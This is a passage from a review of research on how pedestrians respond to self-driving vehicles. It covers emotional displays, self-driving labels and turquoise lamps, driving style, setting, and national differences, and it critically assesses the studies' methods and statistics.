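These figures probably overstate how well people can read the eyes. Someone who sees a pedestrian deliberately blocking a car can guess that the car is meant to be angry without looking at its eyes. Some participants did choose the emotion they thought suited the situation. The researchers could have measured this effect by including the same scenes with neutral eyes. Happiness was also easy to pick because it was the only clearly positive emotion on the list.

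People who misread an expression often didn't realize it. Online participants who misread fear rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 7 on average, almost as high as the 6.4 of those who read it correctly.

In both groups, 46 per cent of participants described the happy eyes as returning the pedestrian's courtesy, like a driver saying thank you. Some in virtual reality thought that a vehicle that looked sad or frightened might prompt bystanders to help it. Others doubted that passers-by would care about a car's feelings or have time to look at its eyes. They also worried that sad eyes would make people feel blamed and that angry ones would look threatening.

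These findings all concern what people thought of the expressions. Participants watched the vehicle interact with animated pedestrians, so they never had to decide whether to move out of the way when it looked sad or stop what they were doing when it looked angry.

### Friendliness without a face

A vehicle can seem friendly without eyes or a mouth. Wang and colleagues showed 25 people a driverless pod in virtual reality. The pod had a plain band of light to signal that it would stop. In three versions, the researchers added either a glow across the whole body, a projection like luminous sea waves on the ground around the pod, or paving tiles that lit up as it rolled over them. They wanted the pod to suit a shared space where people come to relax as well as to get somewhere.

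Six of the 25 participants compared the pod to a living thing, and some said the waves reminded them of breathing or a heartbeat. One thought the tiles created the friendliest atmosphere. Twelve ranked the tiles first, and on average participants preferred both the tiles and the waves to the plain band.

Wang and colleagues also found that people who considered a display attractive tended to feel safer with it, with correlations ranging from 0.50 for the tiles to 0.82 for the glowing body. The researchers infer that attractive displays are likely to make people feel safer. If so, people should have felt safer with the displays they preferred, but their safety ratings for the tiles and the waves were not significantly higher than for the plain band, and their ratings for the glowing body were significantly lower. The correlations could instead mean that people who like this kind of vehicle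 rate it highly on everything. However, with only 25 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in felt safety.

Even someone who misread the glowing body could find it polite. One participant felt as if it were saying "Excuse me, please move".

### The case for friendly design, and the objections

*How Can Autonomous Vehicles Convey Emotions to Pedestrians?* gives two reasons for vehicles to express emotions. People may empathise with a self-driving car and accept it more readily if they see it as a social being rather than a mindless machine. An expression could also calm people when they disagree with what the vehicle has done. The sociability ratings fit this argument, and pleasant encounters have some value in themselves, especially in places where people go for fun.

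People can misread a vehicle's emotional expressions. Almost everyone recognised a smile, but pedestrians could still misunderstand what it means. In Nottingham, the car smiled to show pedestrians that it was giving way to them. In the 2024 animations, the vehicle looked happy because a pedestrian had given way to it, and it then drove on. Someone who had learned the first meaning could step out in front of a vehicle using the second. Companies could agree on one meaning, or use words and braking instead to show who goes first.

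A more serious worry is that a friendly look makes people trust the vehicle more than they should. Large and colleagues describe an experiment in which an automated car had a human name, a gender and a voice. Its occupants trusted it more than a car without these features and were less likely to blame it after an accident, although the features didn't make it drive any better. Pedestrians could likewise trust a smiling car too much, and Klatt and colleagues' result suggests that they may leave a large, friendly-looking one slightly less room.

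Supporters can reply that a vehicle's expression sometimes carries information. If its eyes turn towards a pedestrian only when its sensors have detected them, the pedestrian has good reason to feel reassured. *i-EyFuze* cites an experiment in which eyes on a vehicle reduced pedestrians' crossing errors, but reports that a vehicle's gaze doesn't necessarily guide people better and that they tend to rely on its turn signals.

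This reply works only for displays that respond to people, not for a smiling grille or round headlights, which look the same whether or not the vehicle has detected anyone. Even responsive eyes can look at only one person at a time. Large and colleagues note that people seldom make this criticism of human drivers, who have the same limitation. That is fair, but a vehicle's eyes, unlike a driver's, are installed as a safety feature, and a pedestrian in a group may wrongly assume that the look was for them.

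The Nottingham study couldn't show whether people trusted the face too much, because the hidden driver always gave way. To find out, researchers would need a display that is sometimes wrong, which they could safely try only in virtual reality or at very low speeds.

A face may also distract people from the road. Pedestrians in Nottingham looked at the face for a second longer than at the car with no display. Large and colleagues expect such curiosity to fade as people get used to these vehicles. The face would then be less distracting, but people might also smile and laugh less.

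Some people dislike any face on a car. Critics have called such faces kitsch and warned of the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when something looks almost human. A simple cartoon face like the Nottingham one largely avoids this discomfort.

Finally, a friendly look might invite bad behaviour. The cars that people find friendly also strike them as childlike and timid, and people have attacked friendly-looking robots. Two participants in the 2024 study suggested that someone taunting a vehicle could be looking for a visible reaction. In that situation, a plain car that displays no emotion may work better.

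## What happens when a vehicle is marked as self-driving?

Pedestrians usually notice the words "self-driving" on a car, and many say the words affect whether they cross. But such labels made no measurable difference to when people crossed in the experiments that have tested them. Most people in Britain want self-driving vehicles to be identifiable, but Volvo has argued against labels because people might take advantage of a car they expect to stop for them.

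### Signs that a vehicle drives itself

A pedestrian might recognise a self-driving vehicle by lettering on its body, sensors on its roof, a coloured lamp, an unusual shape or an empty driver's seat. Any of these cues can be misleading. The Sydney car had labels and sensors even though a person was driving it, and some self-driving cars look much like ordinary ones.

"Self-driving" signs on a car are easy to notice, at least on a quiet road. Rodríguez Palmeiro, Van der Kint and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, sent a car with these signs towards 24 people, and 20 noticed them. 19 of those 20 found a sign on the roof clearer than signs on the bonnet and door. The roof sign faced them, whereas lettering on a bonnet lies almost flat.

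Roof sensors attract much less attention. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not all explicit cues help communicate*, tracked people's eyes as they watched a car approach on a screen. People looked at the roof area in 8 per cent of trials, compared with more than 80 per cent for the grille, bonnet and windscreen. The car had a roof sensor in two-fifths of the clips, so people looked at the sensor in at most about a fifth of the clips that showed it.

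An unusual shape helps some people recognize a self-driving vehicle. In *Studying pedestrians' crossing behavior when interacting with automated vehicles using virtual reality* (Nuñez Velasco, Farah and colleagues, 2019), 32 of the 55 people shown a small automated shuttle knew that it was automated. Most of them were students or staff at Delft University of Technology, so the general public might recognize it less often. People often miss an empty driver's seat, as the Delft cyclists showed, but those who notice it are the most likely to believe that a car is driving itself.

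### A newspaper at the wheel

Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues ran their experiment on a closed road at the edge of the Delft campus. The person in the driver's seat of a white Toyota Prius only pretended to drive while the passenger controlled the car with a joystick, so the "driver" could read a newspaper as the car approached. The researchers told participants the study was about pedestrians and vehicles but did not mention automation.

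Each participant stood with their back to the road and turned round when the car was 70 metres away. They walked to the kerb, stepped forward when they would first be willing to cross, and stepped back at the last moment when they would still cross. The ethics committees did not allow them to step onto the road. The car's distance when they stepped back was the shortest gap they would accept, so a longer distance means more caution.

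The table averages the results for cars coming from the left and from the right. Participants rated their own stress from 0 to 10.

| What participants saw | Who controlled the car | Distance at the step back | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver, no signs | Driver | 20.2 m | 2.8 |
| Attentive driver, no signs | Passenger | 19.4 m | 2.4 |
| Driver reading a newspaper, no signs | Passenger | 19.1 m | 2.8 |
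| Inattentive driver, signs on bonnet and door | Passenger | 19.6 m | 2.8 |
| Inattentive driver, sign on roof | Passenger | 19.6 m | 2.5 |

The first row is a poor comparison because the car approached faster when the driver controlled it normally. Neither the gap nor the stress rating differed significantly among the other four rows. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the true difference between the roof sign and the attentive driver could still be about 2 metres in either direction. That is 0.6 seconds at the car's speed of about 12 km/h, so the sign could still have a modest effect.

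Of the 20 participants who noticed the signs, 14 said the signs had influenced their decision. Seven said they had felt less safe, less certain or more careful, while three had assumed the car would stop for them. A label that makes some people more cautious and others bolder can change individuals' behaviour without changing the average gap.

But people's answers straight after each encounter suggest that any influence was small. When the researchers asked what had made them step back, they mostly mentioned the car's speed and distance. Signs made up 12 per cent of the reasons people gave in the encounters with signs, and the newspaper made up 23 per cent in the encounters where it appeared.

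The experiment can't isolate the effect of the signs, because the car never had a sign and an attentive driver at the same time. It also tells us more about how people react to a sign than about how they react to a car they believe is driving itself. Of the 20 participants whose answers on this point could be heard over the wind on the recordings, nine thought a person had been driving throughout and two weren't sure. They may have seen the words "self-driving" and not believed them.

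Dey and colleagues, who hid the driver in half their clips, similarly found that it made no significant difference whether people thought a car was automated. By contrast, *Pedestrians' road crossing behaviour in front of automated vehicles* (Razmi Rad, Homem de Almeida Correia and Hagenzieker, 2020) found that whether the approaching vehicle was automated significantly affected people's decisions. Its 60 participants guided a figure across a road on a computer screen to catch a train. One possible reason for the different result is that they had just filled in a questionnaire about driverless vehicles, so they knew what the study was about and had a reason, which ordinary pedestrians lack, to treat the two kinds of vehicle differently.

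### What draws the eye and what helps people decide

In an eye-tracking study, Lyu and colleagues separated the effects of several signs that often appear together on real vehicles. Sixty people each watched 50 clips of a car approaching at 50 km/h and pressed a key when they would cross. The car braked and stopped 4 metres away in half the clips and drove past in the rest.

The researchers started with an ordinary car and changed one thing at a time. They removed the driver, then put lettering on the bonnet, then added a roof sensor, and finally fitted an external display in the grille. When the car was going to stop, the display showed a moving pedestrian symbol. These are the results for the clips in which it stopped:

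| Version of the car | Average time until people would cross | Clarity (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible driver | 8.61 s | 7.5 |
| No driver | 8.62 s | 7.2 |
| No driver, lettering | 8.61 s | 7.1 |
| No driver, lettering, roof sensor | 8.65 s | 7.4 |
| No driver, lettering, roof sensor, display | 7.52 s | 8.7 |

Only the display made people decide sooner. The car stopped 8 seconds into the clip, and people usually waited until just after that. With the display, they were ready to go about half a second before the car stopped. The display lit up when the car began to brake, so people didn't have to watch the car slow down for several seconds before they were sure.

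The lettering drew people's eyes to the bonnet but did not help them decide. Lyu and colleagues think it may have confused people, which is plausible because "self-driving" describes the car but not what it is about to do. The evidence that the lettering confused people is weaker than the evidence that it drew their eyes. Clarity ratings fell only slightly, and the researchers' tests appear to treat more than 1,400 trials as if each came from a different person, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

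These participants took no longer to decide despite the extra looks. But on a busy street, someone reading a car's bonnet may miss a cyclist coming the other way. The experiment had only one vehicle at a time, so it couldn't measure that risk.

When the car didn't stop, its appearance had no significant effect on timing, and people waited for it to pass in 92 per cent of trials. In these trials, the display showed a flashing symbol of an automated car, meant as a warning. People rated this version as clearer than the others, yet slightly more of them crossed in front of it. The researchers didn't test whether this increase was more than chance. The increase is still a reason for caution, because some people may have confidently misread the symbol.

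Participants again gave the lettering more importance than their decisions suggest. Afterwards, 68 per cent rated it as important in deciding whether to cross, compared with 41 per cent for the presence of a driver. People may assume that anything they noticed influenced them. We also can't tell how well the display would work on a plain car, because it appeared only with the lettering and the sensor.

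### Trusting the technology and still waiting

In the Dutch virtual-reality experiment described earlier, Nuñez Velasco and colleagues found that people who recognised the shuttle as automated trusted automated vehicles more but were less willing to cross. Participants watched 360-degree films of either the shuttle or an ordinary Volvo approaching. Each film ended when the vehicle was two or four seconds away, and participants then said whether they would cross.

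The 32 people who recognised the shuttle would have crossed in 51.9 per cent of trials, compared with 58.7 per cent for the other 23. Yet those who recognised it scored higher for trust in automated vehicles, at 5.1 out of 7 compared with 4.3.

Both results can be true if, as the researchers suspected, people were thinking of better, future vehicles when they answered the trust questions but of a present-day shuttle when they decided whether to cross.

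A group can trust a vehicle more and still cross less, even if trust makes people more willing to cross. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point of trust raised the odds of crossing by about 30 per cent. Among people with equal trust, those who recognised the shuttle had 47 per cent lower odds of crossing than those who didn't. Their additional 0.8 points of trust would raise their odds by only about 23 per cent, so overall their odds would still be about a third lower.

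The results are only weak evidence that recognising an automated vehicle makes people wary. The crossing percentages include the trials with the ordinary Volvo, and the difference between the two groups of people didn't depend significantly on which vehicle was approaching. If recognition caused the caution, we would expect it mainly in front of the shuttle. The people who recognised the shuttle may have been more careful pedestrians anyway, perhaps because they knew more about traffic and vehicles.

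The difference was also barely significant (p = 0.04). A better test would be to tell a random half of the participants that the shuttle was automated, which would spread careful people evenly between the two groups.

### The case for labels and the case against

In 2016, Volvo was preparing to put 100 unmarked self-driving cars on British roads. According to Marketplace's *Volvo is leaving its driverless cars unmarked to avoid bullying* (2016), the company feared other drivers would drive erratically or slam on their brakes to make the cars react. IBTimes UK's *Autonomous Volvos will look like normal cars to prevent bullying* quotes Erik Coelingh, a senior Volvo engineer: "Just to be on the safe side they will all be unmarked cars."

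Coelingh was fairly sure that people would challenge marked cars, but admitted that he didn't know how they would react. He thought it would be scientifically interesting to mark some cars and leave others unmarked. Volvo's other support came from a London School of Economics survey of nearly 12,000 drivers, which found that aggressive drivers would try to take advantage of self-driving cars. The survey shows only what drivers say they would do, and pedestrians may act differently because they have no vehicle to protect them when they step out in front of a car.

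Most of the UK public favours labelling self-driving vehicles. *A survey of UK public attitudes* covers the views of 4,860 people in 2021. *Debate worth having*, a blog post by the mapping company HERE, reports that 87 per cent agreed that other road users must be able to tell when a vehicle is driving itself, while 4 per cent disagreed. Space Daily's *UK public want self driving cars to be labelled* reports 86 per cent support. Experts were more divided in a separate survey, with nearly half in favour and almost a third against.

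A US survey by the motoring organisation AAA and Harvard researchers found some of the same concern. Only 35 per cent of drivers knew that some states allowed self-driving test vehicles on public roads, according to AutoInc.'s *Drivers should know if they are sharing the road*. Of the 36 per cent who opposed such tests, half worried that drivers wouldn't know whether a nearby vehicle was self-driving.

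Supporters of labels argue that people have a right to know which vehicles are self-driving, especially while companies are still testing them on public roads. Self-driving vehicles may also behave differently from human-driven ones, and people can learn what to expect only if they can tell the two apart. If an unmarked self-driving car hesitates at a junction, for example, a pedestrian won't know to expect the same from other self-driving cars.

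One objection, which HERE points out, is that a label could suggest that the people around a vehicle, rather than its manufacturer, are responsible for coping with it. After a collision, a company might argue that the pedestrian had been warned. A label also may not reassure anyone. In the British survey, more people said they would be comfortable as pedestrians around human-driven vehicles than around self-driving ones, so pedestrians would often learn from a label that a vehicle was the kind they were less comfortable with.

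The objection that people will exploit labelled cars is harder to assess. British respondents mostly expected drivers, and to a lesser extent pedestrians, to take advantage of cautious self-driving vehicles, but still wanted the vehicles to be identifiable. The Delft experiment found no general shift towards shorter gaps, although participants could not step into the road and make the car stop. One participant let the car come closer when he saw the newspaper, because he assumed the car was self-driving and would always yield. One person in 24 is too few to estimate a rate, but a few people like him among the hundreds of pedestrians a robotaxi passes each day would be enough to hold it up regularly.

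Many companies can't use Volvo's solution, because a car with large roof sensors is recognisable with or without a label, at least to people who know what the sensors are. The choice between marked and unmarked matters most for cars with sensors small enough to hide.

### Turquoise lamps

Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues point out that a car with "self-driving" painted on its door still shows the sign when a person takes over. A lamp that comes on only while the car is driving itself avoids this problem, and regulators and manufacturers have mostly settled on turquoise, a blue-green colour, for such lamps.

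In the United States, the main specification is a recommended practice from the engineering body SAE. Manufacturers may follow it, but it is not itself a law. Nevada considered a similar signal early on, and Bruce Breslow, then director of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, called it the "Bresbulb". Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet law, notes that Mercedes already uses turquoise lamps to show that its Level 3 system is on. A Level 3 system drives the car in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over.

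European countries apply vehicle rules drawn up at the United Nations, where the requirements for these lamps are still in draft. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a proposal from an international group of lighting experts, would make turquoise lamps compulsory at the front and rear. They would switch on automatically in fully automated mode, with no manual control. A later draft, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, sets requirements only for vehicles that have the lamps and tentatively lets countries ban them. The UN group was still receiving proposals in November 2026.

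Many carmakers had already fitted the blue lights, but Sixth Tone (2026) reports that the Chinese government stopped their use on new vehicles from 27 July, apparently without affecting existing ones. The current standard allows only white, red, yellow and amber exterior lights, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China's MIIT bars automakers from offering blue ADAS indicator lamps*. A state-affiliated standards institute said that companies had used the blue lights excessively and improperly, and that a new national standard was under revision.

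This doesn't mean China has rejected the idea. Driving Vision News reports that the drafters removed a turquoise lamp from the final text of an earlier Chinese lighting standard while they looked for consensus. GlobalAutoRegs records that in November 2026 China submitted a survey to the UN group with recommendations for dedicated lamps, common technical requirements and enforcement against unauthorised lamps.

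Enforcement matters because the Chinese lights were also used for driver-assistance systems, which a human has to supervise. A pedestrian learns little from a colour that can mean either that the car is driving itself or that a person is supposed to be watching the road.

Even a well-regulated lamp probably wouldn't help people decide when to cross. In the eye-tracking study, people decided a second sooner because the display showed that the car was stopping. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) describes a September proposal for a steady light that would change in brightness only to dim at night. It would look the same whether or not the car was about to stop, so for a pedestrian it would work more like the lettering than the display. The proposal gives other reasons for the lamps: they could improve social acceptance, help the authorities manage traffic and enforce the rules, and make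 it easier for emergency vehicles to get through.

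## How much depends on the place and on how the vehicle drives?

The Sydney car drove slowly and considerately through a calm campus, which might explain why people behaved well around it whatever it looked like. In experiments, people cross far more often when a vehicle gives way, and zebra crossings and traffic lights also clearly affect whether they cross. But some people remain uneasy around a slow self-driving vehicle even when it stops for them.

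### Defensive and aggressive driving

Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, put 30 people, nearly all of them students, into virtual-reality headsets on a treadmill that let them walk in any direction. Participants carried balls across a street one at a time, so they had a reason to keep crossing and were less likely to realise that the researchers were studying how they crossed. Empty self-driving cars approached at 15.6 metres per second (56 km/h) and drove in one of three styles:

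| | Defensive | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the car reacts to a pedestrian | 50 m | 30 m | 10 m |
| Speed past someone waiting to cross | 4 m/s | 7 m/s | 15.6 m/s |
| Space left when stopping for someone in its lane | 3 m | 2 m | 1 m |

Each participant experienced all three driving styles, both at a crosswalk with a traffic light and at one without. The cars always stopped for anyone in their lane, but the researchers didn't tell participants this.

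People noticed the differences, rating the three styles at 2.7, 3.4 and 4.2 out of 7 for aggressiveness. Those who found a car more aggressive also trusted it less, with a correlation of −0.47. This may partly reflect attitudes to self-driving cars rather than the driving itself, because the same people gave both ratings after each condition, and someone who dislikes such cars may rate them badly on everything. The driving style the researchers programmed correlated with trust at only −0.08. The traffic light had a clearer effect, with a correlation of 0.33, which implies that trust was about 0.7 points higher on the seven-point scale when there was a light.

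The traffic light also weakened the link between perceived aggressiveness and trust. Jayaraman and colleagues explain this by pedestrians' uncertainty about whether a car will stop. Pedestrians can look for clues in how the car drives, but at a traffic light they have another clue, because they expect a self-driving car to obey a red light however fast it approaches.

A simpler explanation is that the light may have kept people from experiencing the aggressive driving, rather than making them more tolerant of it. The cars stopped at red, so anyone who pressed the button and waited could cross in front of stationary traffic without finding out how late an aggressive car brakes. Participants rated the cars as less aggressive at the light, although the cars used the same three driving styles there.

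When trust was higher, people came closer to the cars and jaywalked more, but they also waited longer before crossing. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that trusting people felt less hurried. However, their analysis used the average trust in each condition, and the traffic light could have both raised trust and given people a signal to wait for, so we can't conclude that a more trusting person waits longer.

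The researchers propose that a self-driving vehicle could drive more aggressively when pedestrians seem to trust it too much, but this would be a risky way to teach caution. A real car travelling at 15.6 metres per second needs about 15 metres to stop, even when braking hard at 8 metres per second squared. If it first reacted when it was 10 metres from someone who had just stepped out, it would hit them.

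### A zebra crossing, a light display and a car that gives way

A later Leeds experiment, *Pedestrian interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Madigan, Lee and colleagues, 2023), compared more of these influences. Thirty-eight people walked across a virtual crossroads in a room-sized simulator. A self-driving car came either from their right or from the road opposite, turning across their path, and always stopped at the junction. It then either drove on or crept forward for four seconds and stopped again to let them cross. In half of the trials where it gave way, a band of cyan light pulsed around its windscreen. The researchers didn't tell participants what the light meant.

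| What varied | Effect on crossing |
|---|---|
| Whether the car gave way | 77% crossed before the car if it did, 26% if it didn't |
| Zebra crossing | People set off 2.9 s earlier if the car gave way, 1.5 s earlier if it didn't |
| Light display | People set off 0.6 s earlier, with no significant effect at a zebra crossing |
| Direction of approach | No significant effect if the car gave way; people set off 0.3 s earlier for the car from the road opposite if it didn't |

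Madigan and colleagues rank the car's movement first and the zebra crossing second. The light would come third and the direction of approach last. Dey and colleagues likewise found that people rely mainly on whether a car is braking. But the ranking isn't exact, because the researchers measured the first effect in percentages and the others in seconds. Part of the first effect also comes from the study design, since a car that drives on soon passes, leaving people less time to cross in front of it.

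For the first three seconds, the car slowed down for the junction in the same way whether or not it was going to give way. In the trials where it didn't give way, 33 per cent of crossings began during this time if there was a zebra crossing, compared with 11 per cent if there wasn't. These people must have relied on the road markings or a guess, because the car hadn't yet shown what it would do, whereas those who waited could respond to its movement.

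A zebra crossing can make people overconfident. British drivers at the time had to give way only after a pedestrian had stepped onto the crossing, and a few participants said the car hadn't stopped when they thought it should.

The light helped where there was no zebra crossing to show who should go first, but it was hard to understand. Of the 31 people interviewed afterwards, ten were completely unsure what it meant. When asked what they had used to decide, only six mentioned the light, while 18 mentioned the car's speed. Some people found it easier to cross in front of the car from the road opposite, and five said this was because the car was moving slowly.

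### Is slow, considerate driving enough?

Driving and place don't fully explain how safe people feel around a vehicle. In the Gothenburg parking garage, people's sense of safety varied even when the car drove in the same way, and it never went faster than about 12 km/h. According to *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, the person in the apparent driver's seat read a newspaper whenever the car seemed to be driving itself, so people may have been reacting to the inattention as well as to the automation.

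The same researchers asked nine people to imagine standing at a zebra crossing. An apparently automated car approached at about 12 km/h, began braking roughly 20 metres away and stopped 5 metres short of them. Although drivers must give way at a zebra crossing, only one of the nine would have started to cross before the car had stopped completely. When an external display signalled that the car was about to yield, three would have started before it stopped. The test was small and had no ordinary car for comparison, so it can't show how much of the caution was due to automation.

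Slow driving doesn't guarantee that people feel comfortable, but it may prevent trouble. At Stanford, the car looked the same on both days, and people walked around it only on the day it drove badly. We have to look at real streets to see whether people shout at slow vehicles or block their way.

### Driverless pods in Greenwich

In early 2018, Hulse observed people around four electric pods in a shared space by the Thames in Greenwich, London. Each pod was 3.7 metres long and had the word "driverless" on its body. A safety operator was on board, but reflections on the windows hid the faces of everyone inside. The pods travelled at about 15 km/h, twice as fast as the Sydney car.

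Before the trial, local people expected pedestrians to face about the same risk around self-driving vehicles as around ordinary ones. Women expected more risk than men did, but when Hulse watched people meet the pods, women did not behave significantly more cautiously.

At a T-junction without a marked crossing, 66 people arrived as a pod was approaching. 48 per cent crossed in front of it, 41 per cent walked behind it and 11 per cent waited. About half of those who crossed in front did so when the pod was within 10 metres, which Hulse classes as unsafe. The pod would cover 10 metres in 2.4 seconds, and an average adult needs about 2.6 seconds to cross the lane. But a pod braking at 3 metres per second squared would stop in about 3 metres, so crossing was less risky than it would be with the same time gap in front of a fast car.

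People were much less assertive when they met a pod while walking along the shared space. Hulse recorded 264 of these encounters, some with joggers and cyclists. When a pod came towards them, 95 per cent of people moved over. When it came from behind, 73 per cent did, perhaps because some hadn't heard it. Most moved towards the open side of the path and away from a tall hoarding. When there were no pods, over half of people walked in the middle or spread out across the path.

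Hulse interprets pedestrians' moving over as a sign of uncertainty and discomfort, partly because pedestrians have been more dominant in most studies of ordinary vehicles in shared spaces. In the Leeds station car park, they went first in 65 per cent of encounters. Discomfort is a reasonable explanation, but people may also have stepped aside because it was easy. Many people in Sydney also stepped aside for a car with a visible driver.

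Only two people tried to communicate with a pod. One young man deliberately stayed in front of it and made it follow him slowly, then swore or shouted at it, made an aggressive gesture and let it pass. Another man put his face almost against the window, forcing the pod to stop, and gestured delightedly at the inside.

One hostile act in 330 encounters is a rate of about 0.3 per cent. If the true rate in Sydney had been the same, the chance of seeing no hostility in 304 interactions would have been:

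(1 − 1/330)³⁰⁴ ≈ 0.40, or 40 per cent.

We therefore can't conclude that people treated the Sydney car better than the pods, even though only the car had a visible driver. The comparison is rough, because Hulse counted everyone who met a pod, while the Sydney team counted only people who visibly reacted.

### Shuttles in European cities

CityMobil2, an EU-funded project, ran ten-passenger self-driving shuttles in seven cities between 2014 and 2016, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. The shuttles travelled at around 10 km/h and carried a safety operator.

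Merat, Louw and colleagues (2018), in *What externally presented information do VRUs [vulnerable road users] require*, surveyed 664 people who had both ridden in a shuttle and encountered one as a pedestrian or cyclist. They asked how safe people felt around the shuttles compared with ordinary vehicles. People on a university campus in Lausanne, Switzerland, felt safer than those in the centres of La Rochelle in France and Trikala in Greece. This appears to support the idea that a campus makes people more comfortable.

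The evidence is weak, however. After the researchers allowed for other factors, the city explained only about 1 per cent of the remaining variation in the answers. The Lausanne shuttle was also a different model, so people may have preferred the vehicle rather than the place. Respondents in all three cities answered using the same two photographs of La Rochelle, one edited to show a marked lane for the shuttle and the other showing a shared space. The Lausanne respondents felt safer than the others only when the picture showed a marked lane. Answers for the shared space, which is more like a campus, did not differ between the cities.

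In all three cities, people felt safer with a marked lane. They mostly thought the shuttle had priority there, although opinion in Trikala was divided. In a shared space, they mostly thought they had priority over the shuttle. Merat and colleagues point out that a vehicle that doesn't meet this expectation could cause conflict. But a vehicle that always gives way can get stuck. On a busy seafront in Sardinia, people and a shuttle sometimes came to a standstill because the shuttle couldn't steer around them, and the operator had to step in.

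Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, examined over 22 hours of video of the same model of automated shuttle in La Rochelle and Trikala. The 516 encounters they analysed included cyclists and drivers as well as pedestrians. Someone crossed ahead of the shuttle in 46 per cent of encounters in Trikala, where it mostly had its own lane, and in 25 per cent in La Rochelle, where it mostly ran through a wide shared space. Someone passed alongside it in 31 per cent of encounters in Trikala and 57 per cent in La Rochelle.

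Within each city, people's behaviour also varied between stretches of road. They tended to keep their distance where there was room. On narrow stretches in Trikala, people travelled close alongside the shuttle more than twice as often as expected if the layout made no difference. Cyclists in particular squeezed past when they could have waited.

Zebra crossings had mixed effects. In the Leeds simulator, people set off earlier at a zebra crossing. At one in Trikala, 22 people crossed ahead of the shuttle, but nine stopped to let it pass even though pedestrians had priority, three times as many as expected. Unlike a simulated vehicle, a real shuttle can hurt people, and some of the nine may not have trusted it to stop.

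People "tested" a shuttle in only five of the 516 encounters (about 1 per cent), by stepping into its path or by getting out of the way at the last moment. The low speed may have helped keep this rare, but so may the operator on board.

The Dutch WEpods were also small shuttles, and ran among other traffic on public roads. Rodríguez Cabezas (2017), in *Safety of Pedestrians and Cyclists when Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, found that people were cautious about dealing with them. Most wanted the vehicles to give some information about what they were doing. People in Gothenburg also wanted to know what an automated vehicle would do next.

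### How streets differ

"Place" covers several differences that could each affect how people react:

| Kind of place | Typical speed in these studies | Who goes first | What people may think the vehicle is for | Who is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 8–10 km/h | Often the pedestrian, by custom | Research or a campus service | Students and staff, who may see it often |
| Shared space | 8–15 km/h | Unclear, though pedestrians often expect to | A trial or a local shuttle | Residents, commuters, people relaxing |
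| Junction with traffic lights | Up to 56 km/h | Whoever has a green light | Ordinary transport | People on their way somewhere |
| Busy city street | Speed of other traffic | Usually the vehicle, except at crossings | A commercial service, if it is a robotaxi | Almost anyone |

Speed matters most for what a vehicle can safely do. A vehicle braking at a steady rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but not emergency braking, the Sydney car would need 0.7 metres, a Greenwich pod 2.9 metres, and a car at 56 km/h 41 metres. A slow vehicle can wait until someone is almost in front of it and still stop without emergency braking, but a fast one has to slow down for people who may not cross. The place therefore partly determines how considerately a vehicle can drive.

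Rules of priority affect whether people see a vehicle's behaviour as rude. Driving past someone waiting beside a busy road is normal, but people may feel that a car has pushed in if it does the same in a shared space.

The vehicle's purpose might matter too, because people may be more forgiving when a research vehicle holds them up than when a commercial one does. But none of these studies told some people that a vehicle was for research and others that it was commercial, so we don't know how much difference this makes.

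A vehicle affects some people more than others. A visitor may meet a shuttle once, while someone who works on its route has to deal with it every day. Eden, Nanchen and colleagues (2017) interviewed shopkeepers and drivers as well as passengers and pedestrians for their study of a Swiss shuttle, *On the Road with an Autonomous Passenger Shuttle*. The time of day and year also matters. Hulse mostly observed people around midday in winter, and notes that summer events nearby would have brought larger crowds, including some people who might have been drinking.

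### Comparing vehicles tested in different places

Companies and researchers tend to test small, slow shuttles on campuses and in pedestrian areas, and robotaxis on ordinary streets. If people treat the shuttles better, the reason may be the setting rather than the shuttles' size or appearance.

Suppose hostility depends only on the place, with 0.2 per cent of encounters hostile on a campus and 2 per cent on a city street. A small pod has 9,000 encounters on the campus and 1,000 on the street. A large car has 1,000 on the campus and 9,000 on the street.

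| | Hostile acts on campus | Hostile acts on the street | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pod | 18 | 20 | 0.38% |
| Large car | 2 | 180 | 1.82% |

The large car appears to provoke nearly five times as much hostility, although people treat the two vehicles identically in each place. These rates are invented, but any comparison between the Sydney car and a city robotaxi has the same problem. Researchers can correct for this problem by comparing the vehicles within each place, as long as both vehicles have driven there. The Sydney car drove on a campus and never on a city street, so no statistical adjustment can show how people on a city street would have treated it.

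The opposite mistake is to attribute an effect of the vehicle to the place, which would be easy to do with the Lausanne survey. Trikala and La Rochelle at least had the same model of shuttle, but they differed in country and road layout. The differences between stretches of road within each city are more convincing, because the layout changed while the shuttles and the local population stayed much the same.

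## Do reactions differ between countries, and do they change with familiarity?

The Sydney researchers also thought local culture might have helped keep people polite. Other studies have found differences between countries, but few show that culture was the cause, because the countries also differed in traffic and in people's experience with self-driving vehicles. The best evidence of a national difference comes from a money game, in which Americans took advantage of a computer player far more often than Japanese people did. Meeting self-driving vehicles repeatedly seems to increase trust, although the studies are small.

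### The hidden-driver car in Mexico and the Netherlands

According to The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public’s Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles*, some of the researchers behind the Stanford study later tried the seat costume in other countries after finding that people in the San Francisco Bay Area were used to seeing self-driving cars.

In *¡Vamos!*, Currano, Park and colleagues (2018) compared 113 pedestrians in Mexico City with 81 in Colima, a smaller Mexican city. People in Mexico City more often kept up their pace and crossed in front of the apparently empty car, while people in Colima more often stopped. The Drive describes some Mexico City pedestrians as playful, nudging their friends towards the car or walking directly in front of it.

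Nationality can't explain this difference, because both cities are in Mexico. A study of only one city would have given a misleading picture of how Mexicans react. Traffic is one possible reason for the difference. Pedestrians in a very busy city may wait a long time for a clear gap, so people in Mexico City may walk out more readily in front of ordinary cars too.

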